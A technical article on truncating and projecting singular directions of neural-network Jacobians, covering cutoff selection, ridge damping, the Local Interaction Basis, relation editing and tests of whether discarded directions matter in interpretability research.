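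Oblique projection can magnify errors because, unlike orthogonal projection, it can lengthen vectors. It lengthens some by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the smallest angle between the removed and the kept subspace. At 51 degrees, as in the second row of the table, the factor is 1.3, but at 1 degree it is 57. A noisy estimate of C makes the errors worse.

### Truncation and ridge damping

If the goal is to invert the Jacobian, to find the nudge behind a given output change, the small singular values themselves cause the trouble. Truncation drops their terms. Ridge damping, also known as Tikhonov regularisation, looks for the nudge d that minimises

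|Jd − y|² + λ|d|².

The second term penalises long answers, and the solution replaces each factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ).

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) has singular values of about 2.005 and 0.005. An output error of (0, 0.01) has a component of about 0.007 along each left singular vector. The three inverses turn this error into nudges of very different lengths.

| Inverse | Factor for s = 2.005 | Factor for s = 0.005 | Length of the resulting error |
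|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.499 | 200.5 | 1.41 |
| Truncated to rank one | 0.499 | 0 | 0.0035 |
| Ridge with λ = 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.0050 |

Both remedies cut the error by a factor of more than 280, but they also lose information about the true nudge. If the true nudge was (1, 0), the exact output change is (1, 1), from which the plain inverse recovers (1, 0). The truncated inverse gives about (0.50, 0.50), and it gives about the same result for a true nudge of (0, 1). This result correctly shows that the two inputs rose by a total of 1, but not which of them changed.

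Ridge damping with λ = 0.01 gives nearly the same answers. It multiplies each component of the plain solution by s²/(s² + λ), which is 0.998 for the large singular value and 0.0025 for the small one. Reducing λ to 0.000025 would keep half of the true difference between the inputs, but also half of the error along that direction, a length of about 0.71. Because ridge damping scales the signal and error along a direction by the same factor, no λ can remove the error and keep the signal.

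Truncation and ridge damping differ most for singular values near the cut. Suppose a singular value moves from 0.099 to 0.101 when we add a few prompts. With a cut at 0.1, truncation goes from dropping its term to keeping it in full, and the full term multiplies errors by almost 10. With λ = 0.01, ridge damping goes from keeping 49.5% of the term to keeping 50.5%. Ridge damping is therefore more stable where the spectrum is smooth, but it also slightly shrinks the trustworthy components and always lets some noise through. Truncation gives a cleaner result when a clear gap separates signal from noise.

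*Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses truncation to train networks. Its Jacobian describes how the loss on each training example changes with the network's weights, and the truncated pseudoinverse of this Jacobian gives the smallest change of weights that best reduces all these losses at once. The method performed about as well as standard training algorithms on small tasks, which shows that a truncated inverse can be useful in practice. It does not show that truncation is better than damping, because the paper does not compare the two. *Sven* also describes an earlier, intermediate method called Half-Inverse Gradients, which raises singular values to a fractional power. For example, multiplying by 1/√s instead of 1/s would reduce the factor for s = 0.005 from 200 to about 14.

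### Where to cut

The best reason to cut at a particular point in the spectrum is a gap that is large compared with the error in the matrix, because the subspaces on both sides of it are stable. In the list 100, 50, 0.4 and 0.3, the largest difference is between 100 and 50, but the largest ratio, 125, is between 50 and 0.4. If the errors are around 0.1, the cut belongs between 50 and 0.4. Ratios are unreliable among the smallest values, where 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² differ by a factor of 1,000 although both may be rounding error.

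A tolerance tied to numerical precision removes only what the computer could not resolve. A common rule discards singular values below

n · ε · s₁,

where n is the larger dimension of the matrix and ε is the relative rounding error, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, the cut is at 0.0005 of the largest singular value in single precision. The rule is cautious, since it allows for rounding errors that add up unfavourably. If the singular values come from JᵀJ, the tolerance applies to their squares, which raises the cut to 0.022 of the largest.

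The least precise step in the computation determines ε. Fernando and Guitchounts computed each Jacobian in single precision, then summed them in double precision before averaging. Summing in double precision avoids introducing new errors, but the tolerance should still be the one for single precision. Bright-Thonney and colleagues set both a maximum rank and a tolerance relative to the largest singular value, so the stricter limit determines the rank.

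Sampling error usually matters more than rounding in an averaged Jacobian, so agreement between two halves of the prompts is a more relevant basis for choosing the cutoff. Let the columns of V and V′ be the top r right singular vectors from the two halves. The sum of the squared entries of VᵀV′, divided by r, measures their agreement from 0 to 1. Two unrelated subspaces of an n-dimensional space score r/n on average. If n = 4,096, a score of 0.5 is strong agreement for r = 40, where chance gives about 0.01, but is no better than chance for r = 2,048.

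The two halves can also decide about each direction separately. Decompose the average Jacobian from one half, call the other half's average J′, and keep direction i only if

uᵢᵀ J′ vᵢ > sᵢ / 2.

This rule keeps a direction if including it reduces the squared error when the first half is used to predict the second. Suppose a direction has a singular value of 0.05 in the first half. If the second half's response along the same pair of vectors is 0.045, the direction stays. If the response is only 0.01, the direction is removed because including it would make the prediction worse. The rule doesn't need a gap between the singular values, but it is somewhat strict because each half contains more noise than the full average.

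Random-matrix theory gives a threshold without splitting the data. For an n × n average whose entries have independent errors of typical size e, the noise singular values extend up to about 2e√n, which was 0.04 in the earlier example with 1,000 prompts. Singular values above this threshold indicate real structure, but their singular vectors may still be inaccurate. When a few real directions stand out from such noise, a true singular value s is measured as about s + e²n/s, and the cosine of the angle between the measured and true vectors is about √(1 − e²n/s²). In the earlier example, a measured value of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a true value of about 0.04 and a vector that is about 30 degrees off.

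Errors in real Jacobians are not independent, so a safer threshold comes from splitting the data in half, averaging the Jacobian over each half, and taking the largest singular value of half the difference between the two averages. Repeating the split 20 times shows how much this threshold varies. The cutoff should be above the largest value found and above the rounding tolerance.

### When there is no gap

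Many spectra decline smoothly, with no natural cut-off. Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the Jacobian spectra of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Under a power law in which the i-th singular value is 1/i, for example, the hundredth is only 1% larger than the next. Their curve averages many Jacobians, however, which could hide gaps in individual spectra.

A common fallback is to keep enough directions to account for, say, 99% of the sum of squared singular values. In the 1/i example, 100 out of 4,096 directions account for 99.4%. This is a good criterion for predicting output changes, but it doesn't show that the other 3,996 directions are noise, and those directions matter most for an inverse.

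When the singular values have no clear gap, it's better to report how the choice of cut affects the results. Words or behaviours that appear with cuts at 50, 100 and 200 directions do not depend on the cut, but those that appear only at 100 may be a product of it. Vectors close to the cut should not be interpreted individually. For inversion, ridge damping avoids an abrupt cut, and its strength λ can be chosen by performance on prompts that were not used to compute the Jacobian.

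### Editing facts with a low-rank inverse

Hernandez and colleagues chose their cut by performance in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, the study that edited Miles Davis's instrument. The edit to a subject's vector h is

Δh = W⁺(o′ − o),

where W is the Jacobian averaged over eight examples of a relation, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse truncated to a chosen rank, and o and o′ are the model's output vectors for the old and new answers. An edit counts as a success if the first token of the new answer becomes the model's top prediction.

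For each of 47 relations, they searched for the combination of layer and rank that gave the most successful edits. The average score of 0.81 in GPT-J therefore reflects the best combination found for each relation, and a rank fixed in advance might do worse. To estimate an upper limit, they replaced the subject's vector with that of a subject for which the new answer is true, such as the guitarist Cat Stevens. For a selection of relations, the edits closely matched this limit across layers.

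The paper repeats each experiment with 24 random sets of eight examples. For countries and their capitals, the edit score was 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and for people's occupations it was about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Scores levelled off after about five examples. These results are good evidence that the edits are stable, but the paper doesn't compare the subspaces, so different sets of examples could give different subspaces that work equally well.

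W underestimates how strongly the output responds, so the paper multiplies W by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J) when predicting answers. This raised the average share of answers that the linear map predicted correctly from 43% to 59%. To be consistent, the paper would also have to divide the edit by β, but it doesn't because edits had to be longer to work. They may need the extra length partly because truncation discards some components of the required change.

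Hernandez and colleagues found that how well linear methods work depends heavily on the relation. For company chief executives, no linear method they tried predicted more than 6% of GPT-J's answers, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. A better choice of which singular directions to remove is unlikely to help there, because the forward prediction already fails and small singular values hardly affect it.

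Chanin, Hunter and Camburu later extended this approach in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*. They inverted the same kind of map to find a direction for each concept, such as "located in France". These directions classified examples better than standard probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why the linear map works for some relations and not others. In OLMo-3-7B, it agreed with the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They built a version of the Jacobian lens from the prompt "{} is known for", using no information about the relation, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the linear map's success. They conclude that success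 depends largely on what the subject's vector already contains. Relations with few possible answers were an exception. The map did well on the gender of names even though the lens ranked the answers low, probably because there are only two possible answers.

Their study also shows how removal can delete the answer. One version of their lens subtracts the vectors of reference subjects before applying the Jacobians:

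mean of Jᵢ(h − hᵢ).

The subtraction removes what the subject shares with the references. For Russia, with other countries as references, it should bring out "vodka" and "Kremlin" rather than "Europe". But if the subject and the references are all French people, it demotes "French", the correct answer to a question about native language. The version with subtraction did worse the more often the references shared the subject's answer. The version without it, the mean of Jᵢh, did not have this problem.

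### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) wanted a set of directions for each layer that is easier to interpret than single neurons. Their method in *The Local Interaction Basis* first removes directions along which activations vary little, then directions that have little effect on the next layer.

The first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the mean, drop directions whose variance is close to zero, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1. The second step computes the Jacobian from these rescaled activations to the next layer, averages JᵀJ over the data, and takes its eigenvectors as the new directions. It drops those with eigenvalues close to zero and scales the others by their singular values. The complete transformation of an activation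 f is

Λ^(1/2) V (D^(1/2))⁺ U (f − mean),

where U and D contain the principal directions and their variances, V and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average JᵀJ, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse that turns near-zero entries into zero. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, because each layer's Jacobian uses the directions already chosen for the next.

Each step removes directions that the other keeps. Suppose activation a varies and affects the next layer, b varies but has no effect, and c would have a large effect but does not vary in the data. PCA alone keeps a and b, and an SVD of the Jacobian alone keeps a and c. The two steps together keep only a. This assumes the data are representative, because c could vary on texts outside the sample.

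The default threshold for near-zero variance is 10⁻¹⁵, regardless of scale. If the largest variance is 1,000, rounding errors are around 10⁻¹³ even in double precision, so a direction with no real variance could exceed the threshold. The second step limits the effect because it weights each direction by its standard deviation, which ranks such a direction near the bottom. A threshold relative to the largest variance would be safer.

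The method worked best on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Among the first 25 directions in the middle layer of each network, they counted those that received input but seemed to affect nothing afterwards. PCA gave 14 of these across the five networks, and the new method gave 3. However, the new method's directions did not correspond to single parts of the algorithm more cleanly than PCA's did.

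For CIFAR-10 images, they used five networks with two hidden layers of 60 units. In all five, their method needed fewer interactions between directions in neighbouring layers than PCA to preserve accuracy. In the network they describe in detail, 25 interactions per pair of layers were enough. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. When they set this direction to its average value for the true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

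The results did not carry over to language models. In GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, the new directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. With either set of directions, 80–95% of the interactions in GPT2-small could be removed before the prediction loss rose by 0.1, and the new method's advantage was small and noisy. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method's basic assumption was wrong. It allows at most as many features as there are coordinates, while language models may represent more features than that by overlapping them.

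Sampling error may have contributed. For GPT2-small, the PCA used 50,000 text sequences but the Jacobians came from only 500. In TinyStories-1M, where it was feasible to use 50,000 sequences for the Jacobians, the advantage over PCA was more consistent. The researchers did not repeat the GPT2-small experiment with more data, because even a similar improvement there would not have made the network understandable.

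The procedure also left outliers in place. A token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions in GPT2-small. The first direction marked whether the token was at the start, where GPT-2's activation vectors are unusually long. Dropping directions with little variance or little effect cannot remove such a direction, because it has a lot of both. To study the content of a text, researchers have to project that direction out deliberately or analyse the first token separately.

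Saini and colleagues had more success comparing images along the top eigenvectors of an average JᵀJ, though without the whitening. They needed only the subspace as a whole to be useful, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues needed each direction to have a meaning.

### Discarding the first singular value

In their study of diffusion models, Ventura and colleagues removed a direction from the top of the spectrum. They divided all singular values by the largest, sorted them, and in most cases discarded the first because, they say, it diverges. They consider this divergence "intrinsic to the neural network training".

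Discarding one large singular value is mostly harmless here because the paper counts the directions in which realistic pictures vary, which correspond to singular values near zero. It reports about 100 such directions for handwritten digits, and the discarded value doesn't affect that count. In a study of the most sensitive directions, the same step would remove the main result.

The way they estimated the Jacobian suggests another possible cause. One of their two algorithms perturbs a picture in many perpendicular directions and uses the network's outputs as the columns of a matrix, without first subtracting the output for the original picture. Each column is then approximately

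f(x) + J dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the perturbation. The term f(x) is the same in every column, so it adds a matrix of rank one, and with d columns its singular value is √d times the length of f(x). This could produce a single outlying value even if the Jacobian has none. Their other algorithm subtracts the outputs for opposite perturbations, which cancels f(x), and they found it more stable for some models.

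If the shared term is the cause, subtracting it before the decomposition is the proper remedy. Deleting the first singular vector afterwards removes it only approximately, because the SVD mixes it with real responses. This cause is easy to check, since the outlier should disappear when the same picture is analysed with opposite perturbations. Perpendicular perturbations also helped, because the random ones used in earlier work gave the sorted spectrum an artificial slope that could hide gaps.

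### A procedure

The following order keeps known nuisances apart from noise and leaves the decision about a cut until the size of the errors is known.

1. **Choose the Jacobian and the units.** Decide how to measure nudges and output changes, and rescale the Jacobian to match. Correct the scale of a channel before considering its removal, since a suitable scale may solve the problem.
2. **List the nuisances before looking at the singular vectors.** Candidates are equal shifts of all logits, the direction that LayerNorm cancels and known outlier channels. Analyse the first token separately if its activations are very different. Writing the list in advance prevents the removal of directions merely because they are hard to interpret.
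3. **Build Q and R.** Run an SVD on the unwanted vectors and leave out near-duplicates. If the unwanted activations correlate strongly with others, do this in whitened coordinates.
4. **Project, then decompose.** Compute the SVD of (I − RRᵀ)J(I − QQᵀ) directly instead of going through JᵀJ. Set aside the zero singular values that the projection created.
5. **Measure the errors.** Calculate the rounding tolerance. For an average over prompts, also compute half the difference between two random halves, apply the same projections to it, and find its largest singular value. The larger of the two numbers is the noise floor.
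6. **Look for a gap above the noise floor.** If there is a wide one, cut there and interpret the subspace before its individual vectors. If there is none, report results for several cuts.
7. **Invert only if the question requires it.** Use truncation with a clear gap and ridge damping without one, and set r or λ on prompts that played no part in computing the Jacobian.
8. **Record what has gone.** Note the number of removed directions, their share of the activations' variance and their share of the squared singular values. Keep the original decomposition, because tests of the removal need it for comparison.

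## Testing what remains and what the removal has cost

Projecting directions out of a Jacobian makes what remains easier to interpret, but can make it a less faithful description of the network. A direction that is hard to estimate may still matter, and a network that barely responds to a direction at one input may respond strongly to it at another. Several experiments in which researchers deleted small singular directions or moved along insensitive ones, then measured the consequences, support this objection.

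### Small singular values in weight matrices

*Small Singular Values Matter*, which compared trained weights with the Marchenko–Pastur law, also tests the effect of removing singular values. It sorts the singular values of each weight matrix in Pythia-410m, a small language model, into ten equal groups by size. It then sets one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measures the rise in perplexity, a score that is higher when a model predicts text less well.

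Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did a lot of damage in every type of matrix. In the matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values, deleting tenths with smaller singular values did progressively less damage. In the MLP's two weight matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle. The smallest singular values of these two matrices also lie outside the range expected for random weights.

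The paper suggests that training can lower a singular value because it helps to weaken one direction relative to the others. That direction can still contribute a lot to the output if activations have large components along it.

Fine-tuning changed which singular values mattered. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values from the language model BERT before training it on a set of yes/no questions left its accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but deleting them after training made accuracy fall sharply. The paper warns that such deletions could also undo a model's alignment, but the researchers tested only question answering. It is safer to conclude that a direction found to be dispensable in a base model needs testing again after fine-tuning.

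Weights that look random can still affect accuracy. The paper compares two small image classifiers, one trained normally and one trained in a way that left its weights close to their random starting values. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values hardly affected the first but clearly lowered the accuracy of the second. The paper's explanation is that later layers can come to depend on fine details of a nearly random layer's output.

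These experiments used weight matrices, and only part of the result applies to Jacobians. Deleting part of a weight matrix changes the network for every input, whereas projecting a Jacobian changes only the analysis. A Jacobian also includes the later layers, which may amplify a direction that one matrix shrinks. If one layer multiplies a direction by 0.01 and the next multiplies it by 500, the total gain is 5, so the direction is not near-null in the Jacobian.

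The ablations therefore show that neither a small singular value nor a random-looking spectrum proves that a direction is noise, but they don't show that a Jacobian's near-null directions are important. Similarly, a direction below the noise floor of an averaged Jacobian has an unknown effect, which may not be zero.

### Directions that matter only on unusual data

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) studied the derivative of a network's trained parameters with respect to its initial parameters. For a small classifier of handwritten digits with 4,810 parameters, they found a large set of directions that seemed irrelevant until the data changed.

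About 3,000 of the singular values were very close to 1, and their left and right singular vectors were nearly identical, so training left small changes along these directions almost unaltered. Belrose and Scherlis shifted the trained parameters along each singular vector and measured the change in the network's predictions. On ordinary test images, shifts along the 3,000 directions had almost no effect. On images of white noise, they had about as much effect as shifts along the other directions, and on digits with inverted colours their effect was not much weaker.

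The Jacobian of an untrained network's predictions with respect to its parameters gave a similar result. On the digit images, it had about 600 extremely small singular values, whose directions overlapped strongly with the 3,000 directions. These small values disappeared when the inputs were white noise.

Neither matrix is the Jacobian of a network's output with respect to its input or activations. The 3,000 directions have singular values of 1 in the training Jacobian, so they are not near-null there, but they have no effect on predictions for ordinary digits. The finding is still relevant to input Jacobians because it shows that insensitivity can depend on the data as well as the network. A direction in a language model's residual stream that has no effect on encyclopedia articles might matter for program code, and a near-null space computed from the articles would not reveal this.

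### How discarded directions can act together

Two directions that are each safe to ignore can have an effect together. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found this problem in activation patching, an experiment that replaces part of a model's activation for one input with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes, researchers usually conclude that the model uses that part.

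Suppose activation b differs by 1 between two inputs but has no effect on the output, while activation c has a gain of 1 but is the same for both inputs. The Local Interaction Basis would discard both. Copying b, c or both from one input to the other leaves the output unchanged. But copying only the component along (1, 1)/√2 changes b and c by 0.5 each, which moves c to a value that neither input produced and changes the output by 0.5.

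In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how readily a search finds such effects. They added hidden pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. In one version, they excluded the 32 principal components with the most variance and the direction DAS had found in the original model.

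When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", the restricted search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, depending on the model and the type of pathway. These figures exclude pathways designed to keep every neuron within its normal range, which the search rarely used. Between 76% and 100% of the successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. A search in the space left after a projection can therefore control the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

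Planted pathways don't show how common the problem is in practice. Liu and Chen tested an unmodified Pythia-6.9B, excluding only the top component and the original direction, and found that none of the 2,232 successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successful patches on a grammar task depended on such neurons. Their detector caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The Pythia result therefore doesn't rule out wrong-mechanism successes that come from unusual combinations.

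### When removal is legitimate

None of this makes every projection misleading, because the harm depends on the claim. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a behavioural null space for a stated set of activations X. It contains every change v for which

f(x + v) = f(x) for all x in X.

Adding or removing such a v is harmless if the claim concerns only the output of f on X. But v may change a layer inside f, so a claim about that layer would need its own test.

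A researcher can therefore legitimately remove known nuisance directions and use the SVD of the projected Jacobian to find which remaining directions most affect the output near a given set of inputs. This does not show that the model never uses the removed directions. Researchers should report what they removed and test its effect on the network, so that readers can judge whether the model uses it.

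There are sometimes good reasons to expect singular vectors to match what a network represents. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small artificial model whose features and weights they could both observe. The top singular vectors of its attention matrix lined up with the features that determined attention. If this also happens in real models, a few singular directions should account for most of a head's attention to a token. Franco and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia. Their result concerns attention weights rather than Jacobians, but the approach is useful for both because it tests an interpretation with a prediction that could fail.

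### Finite nudges against the linear prediction

The Jacobian predicts that a step of length t along the right singular vector vᵢ changes the output by t sᵢ along uᵢ and by nothing in directions orthogonal to uᵢ. Both predictions need checking at a range of step sizes.

Belrose and Scherlis did this for training by shifting the initial parameters and retraining the network. Along a direction from the group of 3,000, the response matched the linear prediction for steps from 0.001 to 1,000. Along the top singular vector, the prediction became inaccurate at a step size between 0.1 and 1. For larger steps, most of the change was in directions other than the predicted one, which measuring only the component along uᵢ would have missed.

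For activations, the steps should be tested with both signs and extend at least to the size of the natural variation along the direction. Very small steps can be lost to rounding error. If a direction has a singular value of 0.02 and activations typically vary by 5 along it, the predicted change is 0.1. A measured change of 3 would count against the claim that the network is insensitive to this direction, even if the Jacobian is exact.

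The linear prediction for a sensitive direction fails if the change in output levels off at small step sizes or is mostly in directions other than the predicted one. Agreement between the predicted and measured changes at small steps shows that the software computed the derivative correctly, but it does not support an interpretation that depends on larger steps.

### Keeping each part in turn

The cost of a projection becomes measurable when the model runs with only part of its activation. Let h be an activation, m the mean over a set of texts and P the projector that keeps the remainder. Two runs replace h with

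m + P(h − m) and m + (I − P)(h − m).

The model runs twice, once with only the remainder and once with only the removed part. The KL divergence from its original predictions measures the damage in each case.

If the remainder contains what matters for a task, keeping only the remainder should preserve performance, and keeping only the removed part should destroy it. If performance drops sharply with only the remainder, the task depends on the supposed nuisance. If both runs preserve performance, the information is present in both parts, not just the remainder. Setting components to their mean can itself produce unnatural activations, so it helps to repeat the test with components copied from other texts, as Cancedda did for dark signals.

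Patching between two inputs needs a third measurement, the effect of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must change the output in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose two inputs' activations differ by (1, 0) and the gradient of the output is (1, 1). Copying the whole difference changes the output by 1. Copying only the component along (0.92, 0.38) changes it by 1.21, because the perpendicular component contributes −0.21. Projecting out the perpendicular component would make the effect of the first component look cleaner and stronger, but the full difference between the inputs does not produce the extra 0.21.

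Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses throughout six language models with up to about a billion parameters. Directions trained with DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The usual training objective favors a large effect, and changing only that objective removed most of the excess. At the last state before the output, directions trained in the usual way typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole activation, while those trained to match its effect came within about 3% of it.

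They recommend a three-step check:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same site, alone and together with another position in the same layer, since some effects appear only in combination.
2. Divide the effect of the part by the larger of these effects. Attribute any excess above 1 to the choice of direction, not to the network.
3. If copying the whole has no clear effect but copying the part does, do not take the result as evidence that the network uses the site.

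They also suggest repeating the measurement with attention weights frozen, because much of the excess within the network came from changes in attention. The check measures only the size of an effect, so a direction with a ratio of exactly 1 could still have the wrong label.

### Random subspaces as a baseline

Removing any 100 directions from a model will usually do some damage, so the damage from removing a chosen subspace means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the damage from removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. If the chosen subspace were no different from a random one, removing it would do more damage than removing any of 99 random ones only 1 time in 100. Damage in the middle of the random results would count against any claim that the subspace is special.

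A random subspace of equal dimension is not always a fair baseline. A random 100-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream contains about 2.4% of an activation's squared length on average, while a single massive activation may account for most of it. A second baseline should therefore remove a similar share of the activations' variance. Otherwise, the test may show only that removing more of the activation does more damage.

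The SVD selects top singular vectors for how much they change the measured output, so they will beat random directions on that measure. The comparison has to use something the SVD did not optimise, such as performance on new prompts. For directions found by training, a stronger control is to repeat the whole search on a model with random weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an earlier benchmark's observation that distributed alignment search (DAS) finds effects even in newly initialised models.

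### Principal angles

Principal angles measure how much a subspace changes with another sample of prompts, another random seed or higher precision. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. As in the earlier comparison of two runs, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of VᵀV′.

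Take two planes in three dimensions that share a line and are tilted by 30 degrees. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the first plane, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.866, 0.5) span the second. With these pairs as the columns of V and V′,

VᵀV′ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.866).

The singular values are 1 and 0.866, so the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. The first angle is 0 because the two planes share a line. Choosing a different pair of perpendicular unit vectors in either plane would give the same angles.

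An angle of 30 degrees is weak evidence that two runs found the same plane, because about 13% of random planes would be that close to the first. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so the first angle between them is always zero and only the second can vary. For a randomly chosen plane, the cosine of the second angle is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that the angle is below 30 degrees is 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.13.

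The same issue makes large near-null spaces look more stable than they are. Two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream must share at least 1,904 dimensions, so at least that many of the principal angles between them are zero for any network. Comparing the 1,096-dimensional spaces perpendicular to each near-null space avoids these automatic zeros and keeps all the non-zero angles. In the three-dimensional example, the spaces to compare are the lines perpendicular to the two planes, which are 30 degrees apart.

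Belrose and Scherlis compared subspaces from different starting parameters by the average cosine of their principal angles, and found them far more similar than random subspaces. Separately trained transformers are harder to compare because two models can compute the same function with rotated residual streams, so large angles between their streams would not be evidence of instability. Comparing subspaces of a shared input, such as image pixels, avoids this problem. If the angles between subspaces from two samples of prompts were close to the random baseline, that would be evidence against interpreting the subspace at all.

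### Moving the cut and changing the data

The advice to report results for several cut-offs also applies to these tests, including the runs that keep each part in turn. Belrose and Scherlis compared subspaces at many cut-offs because their 3,000 directions had no sharp boundary.

Liu and Chen's results for the unmodified Pythia-6.9B show how much the cut can affect the search's success. The table gives the average share of examples on which the restricted search still produced the intended answer.

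| Task | 1 component excluded | 4 excluded | 32 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 30.4% | 27.2% | 1.1% |
| Matching verb to subject | 32.7% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
| Identifying who receives an object | 23.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% |

The full series suggests that the information about gender extends over more than four components but is hard to use without the first 32. A researcher who tested only the exclusion of four components might conclude that the information lies mostly outside the removed subspace, and testing only the exclusion of 32 would suggest the opposite.

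Held-out prompts provide a further test, but they need to differ from the original prompts in form and subject as well as in the names they contain. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested their trained directions on held-out prompts about cities and other entities. They had found 224 cases where a single direction could have a larger effect than the whole activation, and in 223 of them it still did on the held-out prompts. This advantage often disappeared when the new sentences had a different construction.

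Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which a patch had an effect that stayed hidden until the context changed. The patch produced the intended answer, A, but when a separate context value rose above 0.75, it produced C. Without the patch, the network would not give C while that value was below 1. They note that testing every possible context is infeasible, and advise researchers to report how far an intervention moves activations outside the null space and to test it in different contexts.

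Measuring distance from normal activations cannot replace such tests. Liu and Chen checked whether two common distance measures could identify the successes that relied on planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, both measures did worse than chance for every model, because these successes tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were.

If a direction the network seemed to ignore changes the output on new data, the original measurement may still be correct for the data it used. The researcher then has to limit the claim to those data or recompute the subspace with the new examples included.
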